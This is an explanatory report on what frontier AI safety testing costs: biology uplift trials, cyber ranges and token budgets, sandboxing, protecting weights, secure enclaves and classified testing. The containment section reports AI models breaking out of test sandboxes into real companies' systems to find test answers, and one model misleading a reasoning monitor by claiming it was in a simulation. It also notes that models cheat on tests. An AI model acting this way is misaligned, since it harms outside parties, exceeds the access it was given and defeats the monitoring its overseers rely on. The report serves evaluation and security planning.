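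The trial's cost can be roughly estimated from the published attendance figures. Participants attended an average of 37 sessions, or 148 hours each, for a total of 22,644 hours and about $453,000 in wages. If eight staff each spent six months on the trial at $10,000 a month, they would add $480,000. The total is about $930,000 before bonuses, laboratory space, equipment, materials and genetic sequencing, so the full cost may well have passed $1 million.

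Another team could save on design because the analysis plan and code are public, but it would still have to pay for the participants, staff and laboratory.

### Small effects need very large trials

Hong and colleagues planned for a much clearer result than they got. They expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the language-model group to complete the core tasks. The usual approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

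n = (a + b)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

where p is the success rate without the model and q the rate with it. The value of a depends on how often the researchers will accept a false alarm, and b on how often they want to catch a real effect. For a 5% false-alarm rate in a one-sided test and a 90% chance of catching the effect, a is 1.645 and b is 1.282. With the planned success rates, the formula gives 73 people in each group, close to the 75 that the team calculated.

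Only 6.6% of the internet group finished. The team later calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The table shows how many people a trial would need if 6.6% of participants succeeded without the model. The wage figures are based on an assumed 148 hours per person at $20 an hour and exclude all other costs.

| Uplift to detect | Success rate with the model | People in each group | Total participants | Participants' wages |
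|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 33.0% | 35 | 70 | $0.2 million |
| 3 times | 19.8% | 109 | 218 | $0.6 million |
| 2 times | 13.2% | 347 | 694 | $2.1 million |
| 1.4 times | 9.2% | 1,788 | 3,576 | $10.6 million |

The required number of participants rises steeply because the formula divides by the square of the gap between the groups, so detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many people. Larger trials also take longer. A trial with 3,576 participants would be 23 times the size of the one in Cambridge, and a single laboratory with the same capacity as Cambridge's would need about three and a half years to run it.

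The cost depends just as much on the difficulty of the task. About 55% of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, so detecting a 1.4-fold uplift on that task would take only 74 people in each group, compared with 1,788 for the full sequence. A developer could save a lot of money by testing easier steps, but it would learn less about whether a novice could complete the hard ones. Recording how far each person gets, as the Cambridge team did, recovers some information from people who never finish.

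Someone also has to decide how much uplift is worrying. Vaccaro and colleagues advise recruiting enough participants to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would raise a safety concern, and give a fivefold uplift as an example. Lowering that threshold from fivefold to twofold multiplies the number of participants by ten, while raising the chance of detection from 90% to 95% adds only about a quarter. The pooled interval in the Cambridge trial has an upper limit of 2.62, which is fairly reassuring about a fivefold uplift but doesn't rule out a doubling.

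*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) tried out a protocol with volunteers and concluded that statistical power "does not make sense for uplift studies". It favors a detailed description of how a model changes what people do, and argues that regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer, though a developer deciding whether to release a model often does. Closely observing a dozen volunteers is still a sensible way to spend a small budget if the aim is to find out where a model helps, and it could help researchers planning a larger trial avoid tasks that almost nobody can finish.

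### Models change before the results arrive

The Cambridge participants gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended, so the results cover a mix of models that changed during the trial. When the paper appeared in February 2026, its references included Anthropic's published safety assessment of a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Researchers can avoid mixing model versions by freezing one for the whole trial. This gives a cleaner result, but it may describe a model that few people still use. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists nine practical problems and classes only one, the instability of the models, as specific to language models, with little precedent in older kinds of trial. The paper draws on interviews with 16 researchers who had run uplift studies or were then running them. Most worked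 outside industry and only one came from an AI company, so the interviews may miss problems that arise inside developers.

It is also hard to keep AI out of the comparison group. Ordinary search engines now include AI answers, which the Cambridge team had to block on every device, and four of the 76 people in the internet group still admitted occasionally using AI tools. As AI spreads, it becomes less clear whether the comparison group should be allowed to use older AI tools. A study that allows them measures what the newest model adds, while a study that blocks them measures what AI adds as a whole and will usually find a larger effect. The choice also determines whether a developer can save money by reusing an earlier comparison group.

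Many of these studies are too small to detect anything but a large effect. The 16 studies in biology and other fields that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants. On a task as hard as the Cambridge sequence, a trial of that size would have a 90% chance of detecting an uplift only if it were at least about fourfold. The researchers did not expect to publish three of the 16 studies, for commercial or security reasons. Other developers can't learn from those three and may pay to answer the same questions.

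### Are question sets enough?

For a model that trails the leaders, usually yes, because a human trial is unlikely to change the decision.

The leading models already beat experts on some biology question sets, so their scores can no longer rule the risk out. High scores don't show that the danger is real, either. Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for their strong results on such tests, but novices who used them were no more likely to complete the core tasks than novices who didn't. In the paper study by Gupta and colleagues, experts gave the model almost identical marks for its chemical and radiological instruction, but it produced material uplift only in the radiological domain.

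A developer with a high-scoring model can assume the worst and pay for stronger safeguards, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, or it can pay for a trial. Assuming the worst will often be the better choice, because a trial small enough to afford can rule out only a large uplift, and waiting for the results would delay release by months. This argument is weaker for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can remove many of its safeguards. Its developer therefore has more reason to find out what people could do with it.

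Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting uplift from benchmark scores, which would let developers use the results of expensive human trials to estimate uplift for models that haven't had their own trial. Their method fits an equation in which each benchmark has its own weight, and each human trial of a model supplies one data point. Even with only two benchmarks, the equation needs at least two trials to set the weights and several more to check its predictions. The Cambridge trial is hard to use as a data point because participants could switch among models from three companies, so its result can't be tied to one model's scores.

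The Frontier Model Forum suggests running laboratory trials periodically to measure the general level of risk, then applying the findings to similar models. A $930,000 trial that informed decisions about ten models would cost $93,000 per model, less than the estimate above for red-teaming one model in all four domains. That saving depends on the ten models being similar enough for the findings to apply to all of them.

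## What does it cost to test for cyberattack ability, and why is the cost rising?

The laboratory trial in Cambridge needed 153 people because a language model can't do physical lab work. In a cyber test, the model itself can attack computers that the testers have set up as targets, so the developer doesn't have to recruit novices. It pays instead for computing and for specialists to build the targets.

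The simplest tests are short security challenges called "capture the flag". Testers hide a piece of text, the flag, in a system with a deliberate weakness, and the model has to exploit the weakness to retrieve it. Software can check the answer, so scoring costs almost nothing. Each challenge covers only one or two skills, such as breaking into a website.

In other tests, the model looks for exploitable flaws in real software. Publicly known flaws are the easiest to score because the testers know the answer, but the model's training data may include descriptions of them.

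The most realistic tests use a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to cross by moving from one computer to the next. A model that does well on short challenges may still fail to cross a range.

### Ten attempts at a 32-step attack

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones to test cyberattack ability. The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model available only to selected organisations, became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

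AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a month later, a newer version of the same model finished the first range in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished AISI's second range, which no model had done before. With only ten attempts each, the first version's true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and the newer version's from 26% to 88%. Because these estimates overlap, the result on the second range is important supporting evidence that the model had improved.

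Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Attempts use so many tokens because the model rereads much of its earlier work at every step.

Ten attempts could therefore use a billion tokens. Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written. If the model reads 90% of the tokens and writes 10%, the average price is $35 per million, and ten attempts cost up to $35,000.

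The bill is lower if the provider discounts text the model has already read. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues note in *The Price of Progress* (2025) that such text costs about a tenth of the usual price. The last column of the table assumes that this discount applies to 80% of all tokens.

| Model | Price per million tokens, read / written | Ten attempts at full price | Ten attempts with the discount |
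|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | $25 / $125 | $35,000 | $17,000 |
| Mythos 5 (June 2026) | $10 / $50 | $14,000 | $6,800 |
| Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | $8 / $40 | $11,200 | $5,400 |

Anthropic announced the Mythos 5 price at launch, and the last price comes from its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The costs are calculated upper limits, because an attempt can stop as soon as the model succeeds.

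AISI's bills suggest that the cost can be much lower. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that in earlier tests with a limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. If at least one attempt used all 50 million tokens, that attempt cost less than $1.20 per million. At that rate, ten attempts at the range would cost at most $1,200. The earlier tests used older models, which were probably cheaper.

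### How the computing bill adds up

The same sum works for any automated test:

computing cost = N × A × T × P

where N is the number of tasks, A the number of attempts at each task, T the average number of tokens per attempt, and P the average price per token.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes 71 short AISI challenges, with five attempts at each and a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt, which allows up to 17.75 billion tokens in total. AISI also runs its short challenges with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, which makes the results easier to compare over time.

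| Test | Tasks | Attempts at each | Token limit per attempt | Maximum cost at $35 per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short challenges, low limit | 71 | 5 | 2.5 million | $31,000 |
| Short challenges, high limit | 71 | 5 | 50 million | $621,000 |
| One range | 1 | 10 | 100 million | $35,000 |

The short challenges could cost far more than the range because there are so many of them. But few testers would pay $621,000, since a model that solves a challenge quickly uses only a small part of its budget. At AISI's reported average of $10, all 355 attempts would cost $3,550. The token limit alone is a poor guide to the likely cost, so a developer planning its budget would do better to run a few attempts first and measure T.

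Few organisations publish what they have spent on a whole set of tests, but *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) reports a cost of about $40,000 to run nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. That paid for 21,730 attempts at an average of $1.84 each. An average attempt used about 115,000 tokens, while AISI's range allows almost 900 times as many.

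The $40,000 covered only one run of each combination. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that running each one eight times, to see how consistently the models perform, would cost about $320,000.

The software that connects a model to its tools also affects the cost of testing. In one web-browsing test that Hugging Face cites, one combination of model and software cost $1,577 and got 40% of the tasks right, while another cost $171 and got 42%, so a high bill is poor evidence that the testing was thorough.

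### Longer tasks need more tokens and more attempts

The number of tokens an attempt needs is growing because models can now work usefully for longer. Older models tended to get stuck early, so a larger token budget mostly produced more failed work. AISI and Irregular, a company that tests models' security skills, found that models released since November 2025 could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allowed. Models solved about 8% of AISI's challenges only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

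The number of tokens a model needs for a task grows roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour's work takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. Doubling the length of a task multiplies the tokens needed by 1.6 to 2. No model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.

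A low token limit can make a dangerous model look safe. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models could reliably do cyber tasks that take an expert about two hours. With 50 million, AISI estimated that they could reliably do tasks that take an expert about 14 hours.

The last few points of a score cost the most. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raises the success rate by about the same amount. In its illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million, a gain of about five percentage points per doubling. Another five points would take 50 million more tokens per attempt, and the five after that another 100 million.

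Knowing when to stop testing is also hard. McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models they compared on the short challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens, and three of the five models on the range were still improving at 100 million.

Dividing the budget for one long attempt among ten shorter ones, which might save testers time, raised scores by only three to six percentage points on the coding and mathematics benchmarks in the study. Newer models generally gained less than older ones. McFadyen and colleagues didn't try this on the cyber tests, but a model can't finish a range that takes at least 30 million tokens in an attempt limited to 10 million.

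The number of attempts matters because an attacker can keep trying. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* recommends calculating the expected cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If ten attempts cost $35,000 in total and three succeed, the cost per success is $11,667. Irregular considers this measure especially useful for attackers with little money who target many systems and don't need to break into all of them.

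Such an attacker might be satisfied with a 5% success rate. At that rate, a tester would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Those attempts would cost up to $206,500 on AISI's range at the April price.

### Do falling prices make up for this?

Gundlach and colleagues found that, from April 2024 to November 2025, the yearly cost of reaching a fixed score on a benchmark fell by a factor of 5 to 10, while the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year.

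Testing can cost more even as the price of computing falls, because the best models use so many more tokens. If the price of computing falls to a tenth but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much computing, the bill is ten times higher. At the rates in the study, a test that costs $10,000 with this year's best model would cost between $30,000 and $180,000 with next year's.

The benchmarks covered science, mathematics and programming, so the result may not apply exactly to cyber tests. The range is wide partly because few models set records, only seven in the science data and five in the programming data. Across all models, the average cost of the programming test stayed roughly constant.

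The cost trend looks less alarming at more recent Mythos prices, which fell by 68% between April and November 2026. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, tasks would become 2.8 times as long over seven months and need 2.1 to 2.8 times as many tokens. After the price cut, an attempt at one of these longer tasks would still cost 10% to 34% less than an attempt at a shorter task at April prices.

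This result depends heavily on how fast models improve. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did much better than the February trend predicted. If task length doubled every three months instead, the cost of an attempt would stay about the same or rise by about 60%. The calculation also uses one company's prices, the first of which was for a limited preview. The calculation may overstate the growth in tokens, since McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models needed fewer tokens for the cyber challenges they could solve.

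There is good evidence that the computing cost of testing the best models rose quickly until late 2025, but it is less clear whether the cost of a single attempt kept rising through 2026. The total cost can still rise if testers add tasks or attempts.

### Replacing tests that models have outgrown

AISI's short challenges have become too easy for the strongest models. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. The newer Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the low limit of 2.5 million tokens, so AISI can no longer use these challenges to measure how much further the model's abilities extend.

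Scores are also rising on tests based on known software flaws. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6% on one such test, CVE Rediscovery, up from 78.3% for its predecessor. Cisco, which makes networking and security products, told Axios that it had to develop its own benchmark because it had no better way to measure its new security models. A Cisco vice president added that if every model scores 95%, companies may have trained their models on the test.

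New tests have to be longer, and people have to do the tasks to show how long they take. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its short challenges and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It has few human timings for the six longest tasks, where they would be most useful.

Suppose a new set has 30 tasks of 20 hours each, and three experts attempt every task at the $150 an hour assumed earlier. Timing their attempts would alone cost $270,000. Tasks of 40 hours would double the cost, and experts who give up must still be paid. For comparison, experts made 71 attempts at the research-engineering tasks in RE-Bench, with a limit of eight hours each, which would cost up to $85,000 at the same rate.

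Harder ranges also need active defenders. AISI's current ranges have none, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms, so a model that finishes one might still fail against a well-protected company. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* concludes that short challenges may be close to their limit and that tests should include active defenders. AISI plans to add monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. Two engineers spending six months building such a range, at about 1,000 hours each, would cost $300,000. Keeping a capable model inside the range is a separate expense.

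Unpublished software flaws may be the most expensive test material. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios in July 2026 that his company had been asked to build a harder version of a popular cyber benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious flaws that nobody had made public. He said EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws on the exploit market, where each can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and the Russian and North Korean governments bid up prices.

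A test with 20 of these flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran a model on it. That is at least as much as the estimate for the Cambridge laboratory trial. The flaws also don't stay useful for long. If the tester reports a flaw to the software's maker, it soon becomes public, and later models may learn about it in training. If the tester doesn't report it, everyone who uses the software remains exposed.

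One AI company told Canal that its model could find new flaws itself. This is plausible, since Anthropic says that Mythos Preview has found thousands of previously unknown flaws, and it would be cheaper than buying them. But a test made only from flaws that one model found can't show which flaws that model misses. It would work better for comparing other models with the first one. Human experts would also still have to confirm that the flaws were real and serious.

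People also have to check how a model got its score, because the score alone doesn't show whether the model cheated or the test was faulty. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organisation METR, told Axios that models are cheating more and learning to recognise when someone is testing them. As an example of a faulty test, Hugging Face describes a customer-service benchmark in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks.

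### Can automation bring the cost down?

Automation has already made tests much easier to run. AISI's open-source tool Inspect connects models to tasks and records the results, and McFadyen and colleagues used it for their main experiment. Kapoor and Stroebl built software that runs tests on hundreds of virtual machines at once, cutting the time from weeks to hours. A developer that uses such tools spends less on engineers and avoids common mistakes, but it still pays for every token.

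Running fewer tasks also reduces token use. For ordinary question sets, researchers have cut computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. For tests in which a model works through many steps, Hugging Face puts the reduction at a factor of only 2 to 3.5, achieved by keeping the tasks of medium difficulty, which about 30% to 70% of earlier attempts solved.

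This method is better suited to ranking models on a leaderboard than to safety testing, where testers need to find the most dangerous thing a model can do. The method would first remove the hardest tasks, which no earlier model could solve.

A more promising approach is to predict the results of expensive attempts from cheaper ones. AISI is developing ways to do this and trying to find the smallest budget at which a model stops solving new tasks. If a model solved no new tasks between 20 million and 50 million tokens, testers would have good reason not to pay for 100 million. AISI still treats the reliability of such predictions as an open question.

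Sharing results would stop several organisations from paying for the same test. Hugging Face argues that using each result from a costly benchmark twice would save more money than all the methods for shrinking tests combined. Sharing will be harder for cyber tests because AISI and Irregular keep many of their challenges private, and publishing full records of the attempts could expose future models to the answers and teach attackers useful methods.

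According to MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, the largest token budget a model can use productively has grown over time, even as the cost of running evaluations has fallen. The savings are greatest for a developer that only needs to know whether its model has reached a level existing tests can measure. If prices keep falling at the rate Gundlach and colleagues found, a $35,000 test would cost between $3,500 and $7,000 a year later for a model of the same ability. A developer with the most capable model can't rely on last year's test, so it also has to pay for new tasks, measurements of how long people take to do them, and perhaps unpublished software flaws.

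## What does a secure place to run the tests require?

A secure evaluation environment may have to contain the model, so that nothing it does in a test affects the outside world. It may also have to protect the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that anyone who obtained them could use to run a copy, and keep hazardous or classified information from people who shouldn't see it.

A developer can protect a model's weights and still fail to contain the model during tests. In 2026, Anthropic found that its models had broken into real companies' systems during cyber tests. Anthropic had protected the weights by running the tests on computers with no access to its sensitive internal systems, and no model copied itself out.

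| Job | Equipment | Staff | Recurring work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contain the model | Isolated computers with no internet connection | Engineers to build and check the isolation, someone to respond to alarms | Checks before each test, live monitoring, repairs |
| Protect the weights | Restricted storage, guarded data centres, interfaces that resist copying | A security team, few people with access | Access reviews, practice break-ins, software updates |
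| Protect hazardous or classified information | Separate computers and storage, and an accredited room for classified work | Vetted or cleared specialists, a security officer | Vetting, inspections, review of reports before publication |

Different tests need different protection. A virology question set needs little containment because the model only answers questions, though the answers may be hazardous. A cyber range needs strong containment because the model is asked to break into computers. Testing knowledge of nuclear weapon design may need all three kinds of protection.

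### How containment failed in 2026

Testers run cyber tests in a sandbox, a group of isolated computers that the model can attack without harming computers outside it. OpenAI's sandbox failed in July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that models running with reduced safeguards exploited previously unknown flaws in software that the sandbox shared with other systems. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find answers to their test.

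OpenAI already had a monitoring system that could have caught this, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Staff had also missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). One internal team had seen forbidden internet access in late May.

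The test itself made the incident worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed among themselves during the incident. Some of the 198 may have had no solution. Having an expert spend ten hours checking each one, at the $150 an hour assumed earlier, would cost $297,000.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which had reached the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic and Irregular, which had built the test environment, had misunderstood each other about internet access. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but the connection was open. In August, Anthropic scanned a set of transcripts that the review had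 missed and found a fourth incident, from January.

The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online. Testers can't always prevent this by disconnecting the computers, because some tests are more realistic with internet access.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Anthropic had generally checked only a sample of transcripts after the tests. Testers who read a random 5% of transcripts would have a 26% chance of seeing at least one of the six, and only after the damage was done. Monitoring every run live costs more, but it can stop an attack while it is happening.

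### What containment costs

Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of practices. They are listed in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026):

1. Run the test in a sandbox with no internet access by default, and verify the settings every time.
2. Have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.
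3. Confirm that each task can be solved.
4. State in the prompt which systems the model may and may not touch.
5. Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run, and stop the run if it goes out of bounds.

The fourth practice costs almost nothing, but the others take staff time and computing. If a developer spends $100,000 on computing for a two-week cyber test, monitoring would add $20,000, assuming the 20% increase that OpenAI gave for its own new safety monitoring.

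| Work | Assumption | Cost (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Building and checking the sandbox | Two engineers for two weeks | $24,000 |
| Live monitoring | 20% of the computing bill | $20,000 |
| A person on watch day and night | 336 hours | $50,400 |
| Total | | $94,400 |

Containment would nearly double the cost of the test. The largest expense is paying someone to keep watch, and the developer needs that person at night because runs are long. Each run in Anthropic's incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. OpenAI expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

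A developer that tests around the clock all year would need 8,760 hours of staff cover, which would cost $1.3 million. It could save money by paging on-call staff when an alarm sounds, or by having the software stop the run automatically. Anthropic's new monitor blocks the action and ends the task before alerting anyone, so a slow human response matters less, but the monitor still has to detect the problem. In Anthropic's later tests, its live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. A separate monitor that reads the model's reasoning after the run missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's repeated claims to be in a simulation misled the monitor too.

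### The cost of a failure

Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July and had restarted them by 31 August, including those run by outside partners. A model awaiting an outside cyber test could therefore have waited up to 39 days. For several weeks, Anthropic also paused higher-risk training environments, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. Some were still paused at the end of August.

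OpenAI paused this kind of training for its latest models intended for release and moved staff to security and safety work. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no amount.

Investigating the incidents also took a lot of work. After finding the fourth, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. If those transcripts averaged 10,000 tokens and Claude read them at $5 per million tokens, that review cost $460,000. On the same assumptions, having Claude read all 481 million would have cost $24 million. Anthropic also engaged METR for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks.

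Anthropic's reassignment of about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy was not a cost of these incidents, because it began in early April, more than three months before the company found the break-ins. It was part of a company-wide effort to protect increasingly capable models. Three months of the engineers' time, at 500 hours each and $150 an hour, would be worth $11.3 million. Most of that belongs in the company's general security budget, since the effort covered everything from customer data to old infrastructure, though by Anthropic's own account it missed the test environments.

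No law required the pauses or the searches, so none of this was a compliance cost. A smaller developer could face much the same investigation after an escape, with fewer people to do it and perhaps only one model to sell in the meantime.

### Protecting the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights gets a trained model without paying to train it. The US research organisation RAND (2024) cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief can also run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring.

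RAND interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels according to the attackers that each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it takes |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic security |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Encrypted disks, staff training, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Tight limits on access, interfaces that resist copying, two independent layers of security |
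| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on output, stricter guarding, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equivalent to Top Secret, eight independent layers |

A hardware limit on how fast data can leave works against theft of a model's weights because the weights are so large. If a model takes up two terabytes and the connection allows one megabyte per second, copying the weights out takes 23 days, which gives the security team time to notice. Ordinary text answers easily fit within that limit. RAND's experts disagreed about such limits, and some thought they would be ineffective and severely hamper legitimate work.

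They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, while others considered that unnecessary or impractical. They agreed much more about the first two levels than about the top two, so the cost of reaching SL4 or SL5 depends partly on whose list of measures a developer follows.

The lower levels may add little to the cost of testing. In a later report, from July 2026, RAND noted that the requirements for these levels are close to industry practice that most frontier developers might already follow. A company has to protect valuable weights whether or not it tests the model. Testing adds the cost of guarding the version with reduced safeguards and giving testers a safe way to use it.

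SL5 is far more expensive. In 2024 RAND judged it impossible to achieve. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, later proposed in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the US government build full-scale SL5 facilities, at a cost of "tens of billions in funding". The proposal starts with small prototypes that could run finished models but not train new ones. Most pre-release tests only need to run a finished model, so the prototypes would be enough for them.

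A cross-industry task force has since drafted detailed requirements. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is designed to protect against attackers with the equivalent of 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion to spend. The draft covers secure buildings, isolated networks and five tiers of staff vetting, and aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. It is intended mainly for companies close to fully automating AI research, so the cost of meeting it is a poor guide to what an ordinary developer needs to spend on secure testing today.

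Visits by outside testers would also cost more at an SL5 site. Only people in the highest vetting tier could enter the protected areas without an escort, and even they would have to work in pairs. One escort for a two-week visit would cost $12,000 in staff time.

RAND points out that securing individual copies of a model has no value once the model is public. A developer that plans to publish its weights still needs to guard them until then, because testing may lead it to change the model or cancel the release.

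### What outside testers may hold

Outside testers usually don't need the model's weights, because they send prompts over a connection to the model running on the developer's computers. Under Anthropic's practices, a cyber sandbox should have no other outside connection, and testers keep the access keys outside it so that the model can't reach them. Testers have to protect the keys, the test material and the results, but they don't need a data centre secure enough to hold the model.

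Some tests need deeper access to the model, for example to study what happens inside it as it answers. Developers are reluctant to allow this. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explains that developers may restrict access to the weights even among their own employees, for commercial and national-security reasons.

Testers also need to keep their questions secret from developers, who might otherwise train their next model on them, even by accident. The testers would then have to pay for a new set.

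### Testing inside a secure enclave

A secure enclave lets the tester and the developer keep their secrets from each other. It is a protected part of a computer chip that encrypts data in memory, so that even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read it. The two sides first agree on the program the enclave will run. The hardware then proves that it is running that program, and each side sends its material in encrypted form. The enclave runs the test and releases only the agreed results.

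OpenMined, which makes privacy software, tried this with staff from Anthropic and the UK institute in an early pilot, described in its *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. They tested GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in place of one of Anthropic's own, using a public set of biology questions. The run took less than two hours, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025). Neither the model nor the questions were secret, so the pilot only tested whether the technical setup worked.

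*Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes a 2026 pilot that tested Google DeepMind's proprietary Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unpublished safety questions, in an enclave on an Nvidia H100 chip. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) ran the first evaluation, and Singapore's AI safety institute ran another with its own questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers couldn't see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the questions or the model's responses. Google DeepMind (2026) presents this as the end of an old compromise in which one side had to hand over its secrets.

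The computing can be cheap. At an assumed $10 an hour for the chip, a two-hour run costs $20. Most of the cost is in the setup. Two engineers working for a month would cost $48,000, though they could reuse much of their work for the next model.

The pilots leave several problems unsolved for national-security testing. Flash Lite is small by Google's standards, but the largest models run on many chips at once, so the enclave has to protect data as it moves between chips. *Double Blind Evals* used prompts, whereas a cyber test needs a network of targets. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes the basic hardware as ready for production, but its proposed system for inspecting a model more deeply still has to be built and tested.

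Security also depends on who has the chip. Thiergart and colleagues note that the makers of commercial AI chips don't claim to protect against physical attacks. In the Gemini pilot, the chip was in Google's own cloud, so the testers relied on Google not to tamper with it. That risk is reasonable for a safety benchmark, but a government would be more cautious with classified questions.

Enclaves also make containment harder. A developer that can't see what its model is doing in a cyber test can't monitor the run, so the tester would have to put a monitor inside the enclave and the developer would have to trust it. For now, enclaves look most useful for private question sets. NIST has an agreement with OpenMined to study such evaluations and expects the work to inform future voluntary standards.

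### Hazardous information and classified information

Much of the information in a CBRN test is hazardous but unclassified. A developer doesn't need government permission to decide who may read the transcripts, keep them on separate computers, or have specialists check a report before publication. That check costs $6,000 if five specialists each spend a day on it.

Classified work requires three kinds of permission. Each person who will see the information needs a personnel clearance, which the government grants after a background investigation. The company needs a facility clearance, which makes it eligible to do classified work. The work also has to take place in a room the government has accredited for that type of information.

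To get a facility clearance, a company needs a sponsor, normally a government agency that wants classified work done. The government also limits foreign ownership and influence, so a start-up with large foreign investors may have to change how it is owned or governed, even if it could easily afford the secure room.

ICD 705, the standard for the most sensitive rooms, covers the walls, alarms, door controls, soundproofing and protection against signals leaking from electronic equipment. The room also needs computers that can run the test. Once it is set up, the company has to pay for maintenance, inspections and security staff.

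If a developer spent $2 million on such a room, used it for ten years and paid $300,000 a year for upkeep, the room would cost $500,000 a year. These are round numbers for illustration, not documented prices. Three full-time cleared specialists at $150 an hour would add $900,000 a year, for a total of $1.4 million a year.

| Models tested each year | Cost per model |
|---|---|
| 1 | $1.4 million |
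| 4 | $350,000 |
| 10 | $140,000 |

Few developers release as many as ten models a year that need classified tests, so it makes sense for them to share a secure room, for example at a federally funded research centre.

Waiting for clearances also costs money. A specialist who waits six months with no other useful work costs $150,000 in wages. A developer can avoid most of that by hiring people who already have clearances or by giving new staff unclassified work, but a company planning its first classified test has to start preparing long before the model is ready.

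Private vetting can't fully replace the government's. Thiergart and colleagues call their five-tier system the strongest feasible private approximation of a clearance, but leave open whether it would be good enough for SL5. Passing the vetting wouldn't give anyone the right to see classified information.

### Nuclear tests and who pays for them

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks. NNSA has the classified information this testing requires. Without it, Anthropic can't write a good test of weapon design or confirm that an alarming answer is correct. Even telling Anthropic which of the model's answers were right could reveal a secret.

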